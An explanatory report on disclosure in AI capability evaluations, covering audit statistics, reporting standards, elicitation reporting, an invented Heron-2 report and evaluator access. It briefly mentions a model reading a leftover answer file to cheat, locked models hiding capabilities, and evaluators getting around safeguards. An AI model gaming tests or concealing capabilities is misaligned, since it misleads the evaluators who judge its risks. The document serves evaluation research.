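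Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the evaluation. The date matters because a company can change the model behind a name without telling users. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether it was on. Most papers (71.9%) describe their prompting strategy, but among those testing models that can use tools, only 5.6% disclose whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) give every setting that applied to the model.

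Readers may not notice what is missing, because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts in the audit draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may never learn that the researchers tested a small model with no tools and its reasoning switched off.

### What the index gap does not show

The audit also measures how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper,

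gap = score of the best model available at the time − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed evaluation date, because most papers don't give one. The audit assumes that researchers ran their tests 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if they ran them on the day of publication and 3.83 if they ran them a year before. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical gap could therefore be much smaller than 10 points, although researchers who record their dates may also be more likely to choose recent models.

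A large gap doesn't mean a paper's conclusion is wrong, because the best model of the time might have failed too. The audit also doesn't separate the possible causes of a gap, which include researchers' lack of money or access and a long wait for publication.

The index gap also does not measure elicitation. If one team asks GPT-4o a bare question and another spends a month building a harness for it, their papers have the same index gap but very different elicitation gaps. The disclosure rates do not measure the quality of elicitation either, since a paper that describes a bad prompt still counts as having disclosed its prompting strategy.

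### What agent benchmark papers leave out

Evaluation reports need to describe more for agents than for chatbots, because the harness and the software environment also affect an agent's score. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two published SWE-bench Verified scores that used different harnesses and differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

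They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Eight introduced tests for agents, and the other four introduced older tests of fixed questions or problems.

| Information | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Which benchmark, version, tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools, limits and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
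| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasons for failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money used to run the models, so a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand. None identified its software environment exactly. Some named a downloadable copy, but its maintainers can change the contents without changing the name.

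Missing costs and failure counts explain more of the gap between the agent papers and the older papers than the harness category does. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this category lowers the agent average because it doesn't apply to the older papers, but by their own scores, removing it would lower the agent average slightly, to about 0.36.

This is a pilot study with one scorer, and some scores are debatable. The SWE-bench paper, for instance, got 0 for its harness, but it tested models without an agent harness, so another scorer might have marked the category as not applicable. All twelve papers introduce benchmarks, so they may not represent evaluators' reports on new models. Still, the study found omissions and no false statements, so having the harness record its own settings may fix most of the problem. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi published short patches that make two open-source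 harnesses do this after every run.

### What the reporting standards require

Several groups have proposed standards for evaluation reports. The *Frontier Lag* team created a checklist called VERSIO-AI. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes a procedure for planning and reporting any AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

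| Standard | Intended users | Status | What it adds about elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2024 guidelines | Evaluators of dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | A reason for every failure, and two declarations about how far the score could rise |
| VERSIO-AI, version 1.2 | Authors of academic papers | Proposal, open for comment | Model version, reasoning, tools, harness, prompting and runs per question |
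| PREP-Eval | Anyone who evaluates AI | Voluntary | A plan made before the tests, and reasons for departing from it |
| STREAM, version 1 | Developers testing for chemical and biological risks | Voluntary | Enough detail for outside experts to review the test |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff who run benchmarks | Voluntary; draft of January 2026 | Advice on settings and on tuning, which NIST calls performance optimisation |
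| International Network's guide, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Voluntary | Every setting tried, including those discarded, and why |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a binding law | Valid, reproducible tests, with elicitation that matches likely misusers |

Only the EU code is closely tied to legal duties. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results under test conditions also hold in real use) and reproducibility. These requirements are broad enough that a developer could meet them without publishing the number of prompts it tried.

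VERSIO-AI, a more specific checklist, has 13 items. Its designers want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three: the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best available models or a lesser one, and whether reasoning was on. Authors could usually cover all three in about two sentences. But the checklist's separate specification has a different rejection rule, based on the model version and evaluation date, and the designers have not yet reconciled the two. All 13 items concern the final test and its interpretation, and none specifically covers how many set-ups the researchers tried first.

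PREP-Eval deals better with that problem because it has evaluators register their goals, design and plan before they start. Starace had published a plan for the GAIA study, for example, so readers know that switching off the models' reasoning departed from it. Elicitation is harder to plan than an ordinary experiment because nobody knows in advance which prompt will work, but evaluators can still commit to a budget, a metric, a stopping rule and a split of the tasks. The International Network also considers pre-registration best practice and describes a version in which evaluators draft the results report before they get access to the model.

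STREAM covers a narrower area. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses it to compare three reports that were among the most detailed available: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen for that detail. The paper argues that more public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

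### METR's report and declarations

Of these standards, METR's guidelines deal most directly with the elicitation gap. Evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and describe why the agent failed. They also list any warning signs and explain whether each is a concern. They then make two declarations:

- They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team could raise the test score by much.
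- They believe that any safety margin they added to the score is large enough.

An outside reviewer can check much of this from the transcripts. Every failed run should have an explanation, and each failure should be one that the guidelines allow evaluators to leave unfixed. These include real failures that evaluators tried to fix during development without success, and non-spurious failures that first appeared on the test set.

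The declarations are statements of belief. A team that tried only three prompts in an afternoon could honestly say that it knew of no easy improvement, because it had done little to find one. METR recommends testing the declarations afterwards, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. These checks may come too late to affect a release, so readers also need to know how much work the team did before making the declarations.

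### Reporting manual work

For manual elicitation, a report should first disclose who did the work and how long they spent on it. If the report is about misuse, readers can then compare the evaluators with the likely attackers. For example, two programmers with a week are a poor substitute for a group of specialists with six months.

The number of hours spent on elicitation can mislead on its own. In Palisade's first hacking contest, the harness that took the most work to build solved no more challenges than some that were built quickly. Evaluators should therefore also report what they spent the hours on, because a month spent repairing a test server does little to help find better prompts.

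Evaluators should report how many prompts and harnesses they tried, including the ones they abandoned, because the best of many scores tends to be partly luck. If they kept no exact count, a rough one is better than nothing. A list of failed ideas is also useful, since a reader may notice an obvious technique that isn't on it.

Evaluators should list every time they stepped in during a test run and quote what they told the model, so that readers can tell whether they fixed a problem or gave a hint. They should also report the score with and without those runs.

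### Reporting automated work

Logs make automated elicitation easier to document, but it involves some additional choices that readers need to know about:

- What the search could change. A failed search over prompts reveals little about a model that needed a new tool. The starting harness and any library of ready-made parts belong here too.
- The builder model, its reasoning effort and its instructions, because each of these can change how good the resulting harness is.
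- The metric, including whether it gave credit for partial progress.
- The number of candidates and of separate searches. If there were several searches, the report should give their average result as well as the best, because someone with money for only one search should expect something closer to the average.
- The compute used by the search and the builder, separately from the cost of running the finished harness.
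- The size of each set of tasks, which ones the builder could read, and how often anyone looked at scores on the final set.

A report on an automated search should still disclose the human work involved, including the hours spent preparing the search. The International Network also wants evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a sample of answers. This check matters more in a search, because any systematic error by the grader affects which candidate is selected.

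### What every report needs

A report on manual or automated elicitation should begin with the purpose of the work, because readers need to know it to assess the choice of budget and harness. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends beginning with the purpose.

A report should give the score at several token budgets, with the uncertainty at each, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving at the largest budget. It should also sort failures into categories and give the number in each. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave full marks for this to the paper on AgentBench, a set of agent tests in eight environments, because it has a table showing how often runs ended in an invalid action, an invalid format or an exhausted limit. Comments such as "the model often misread the screen" are less useful because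 they don't tell readers how many runs failed that way.

The International Network recommends several further disclosures. Evaluators should name the company hosting the model, because hosts can run the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. They should state whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them. They should report any output stating that the model was being tested. They should also keep complete logs, labelled as debugging, development or final runs, so that a reviewer can check whether the final set stayed unused until the end.

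Finally, the report should disclose what the evaluators know they left undone. If they expect that fine-tuning or a larger budget would help, they should say so.

### An invented report

Here is a short report on an imaginary model called Heron-2.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how well a small criminal group with $5,000 could use Heron-2 to break into office networks. The developer promises stronger safeguards if the score could reach 70%. |
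| Model | Version heron-2-0914, from the developer's own service, at high reasoning effort, with refusals and filters removed |
| Dates and access | 2–20 October 2026 (13 working days). Prompts and outputs only, with no fine-tuning. The developer read a draft and asked for no redactions. |
| Tasks | 150 in all: 5 for exploration, 85 for development and 60 for the final test |
| Manual work | Two engineers, one with six years in security testing, spent 90 hours and tried 14 harnesses. The best solved 41 of 85 development tasks (48%). |
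| Automated work | The builder, Heron-1, could change prompts, memory and tools. Three searches tested 40 candidates each by the number of tasks solved. The best harness from each search solved 47, 44 and 42 of the 85 development tasks. Cost: $4,100, plus 12 hours of preparation. |
| Final scores, best searched harness | 21 of 60 (35%) with 1 million tokens per task, 27 (45%) with 5 million and 31 (52%) with 20 million |
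| Final score, best hand-built harness | 25 of 60 (42%) with 5 million tokens per task |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the 52% score: 39% to 64% |
| Interventions | Two restarts of crashed machines, and no hints |
| Cheating | The model read a leftover answer file in two runs. The evaluators deleted the file and reran both tasks. One rerun succeeded. |
| Failures with 20 million tokens | 12 ran out of tokens, 9 misunderstood the target system, 5 gave up early and 3 misused a tool |
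| Known ways to improve | More tokens, a prompt that discourages giving up, and fine-tuning |
| Declarations | The evaluators do not make METR's first declaration, because they know of easy improvements. They propose no safety margin. |

Heron-2 scored 52%, below the developer's 70% limit, but 12 of its failed runs ran out of tokens. If all 12 had succeeded with a larger budget, the score would have been 43 out of 60, or 72%. They probably wouldn't all succeed, but the evaluators can't rule out a score above the limit without testing larger budgets. Someone who saw only the 52% might conclude that the model was safely below the limit.

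METR would also count the five runs in which the model gave up early as spurious failures. The evaluators should have changed the prompt and rerun them before publishing.

The report doesn't establish whether the automated search beat the engineers. With 5 million tokens, the harness it found solved only two more of the final tasks than the hand-built one. With the same budget, its score fell from 55% of the tasks in development to 45% in the final test. Some of that drop is probably because the search chose the harness with the best development score, and a best score tends to be partly luck. But a 10-point difference between sets this small could also arise by chance.

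### How access limits outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can report only on what the developer lets them test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it and time to work on it. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
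|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings, with the ability to fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

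At AL1, evaluators can build harnesses, run prompt searches, and may get a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But they can't examine its internal activity or train it as they wish. In the experiments with locked models, fine-tuning was the most reliable way to recover hidden capabilities. A low score at AL1 is therefore weaker evidence for an upper bound on the model's capabilities than the same score at AL3.

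Information from the developer can matter as much as access to the model. If the developer shares its results and methods, evaluators can look for techniques it missed and check whether it tested a fine-tuned version of the model. Otherwise, they may spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

Evaluators often have little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's time-horizon tests alone take longer than that, so such a short period leaves little room for new elicitation.

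The EU code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Under their interpretation, which is not a legal definition, a company could in some cases satisfy the code by giving evaluators only prompts and outputs.

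### Who decides what evaluators publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

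In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These terms are better than a developer's veto, but they still affect what the public learns. An agreed scope can leave out the most worrying capability, and a delayed report may appear after the model is in use. Redactions can also be substantial, as they were in METR's October assessment of research at Anthropic.

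Reports should state who chose the evaluation's scope, how long the evaluators had, whether the developer saw a draft, and what kinds of material the developer removed. If they are free to do so, the evaluators should also say whether the removed material supports or weakens their conclusion.

Some evaluators publish separately from the developer. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, released its own report on GPT-5.5 and plans to publish more when that would help transparency. It follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Charnock and colleagues quote the standard's requirement for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluation covers. The standard doesn't list which methods of access each kind of test needs, so evaluators and developers still have to negotiate access.

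### Disclosure and security

Developers have some good reasons to limit access and publication. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters may learn how to defeat them. Even the probabilities of possible next words can help someone work out the model's size. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

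Evaluators can't withdraw a dangerous prompt once it is public. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, divides information into three tiers. Evaluators would publish the main findings, public benchmark results, analysis methods and limitations. They would share detailed evaluation methods and general descriptions of model enhancements only within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities and private datasets confidential.

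This arrangement protects hazardous details, but it could also hide evidence the public needs to judge the elicitation. "Model enhancements" would presumably include many of the techniques that raise a score. If a report leaves them all out, readers can't tell whether the score came from a month of serious work or an afternoon of prompting.

Much of the useful information is harmless to disclose, however. Attackers gain very little from learning that a team worked for 90 hours, tested 120 candidates or set aside 60 tasks. Evaluators can usually publish such numbers even when they have to keep the prompts and the scoring program private.

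They can also prove later that they haven't changed the private material. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's reporting template accepts a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text, in place of the system prompt. Anyone who later receives the prompt can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches, but nobody can recover a long, unpredictable prompt from the hash.

Reports should also distinguish information withheld for security from information withheld for commercial reasons. A developer may want to hide how much a test cost or how poorly its own harness performed, but neither fact would help someone build a weapon. If evaluators label each omission as a security risk, a trade secret or private data, readers can at least see how much the developer withheld for its own benefit.

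Evaluators should decide what to disclose before they see the results. The Frontier Model Forum allows many items to move between tiers depending on what an evaluation finds, which makes sense because a method that failed is usually safer to publish than one that worked. But if evaluators publish full details only when a model looks safe, a missing section will suggest that they found something dangerous. They can avoid this by committing in advance to publish a set of harmless details whatever the score.
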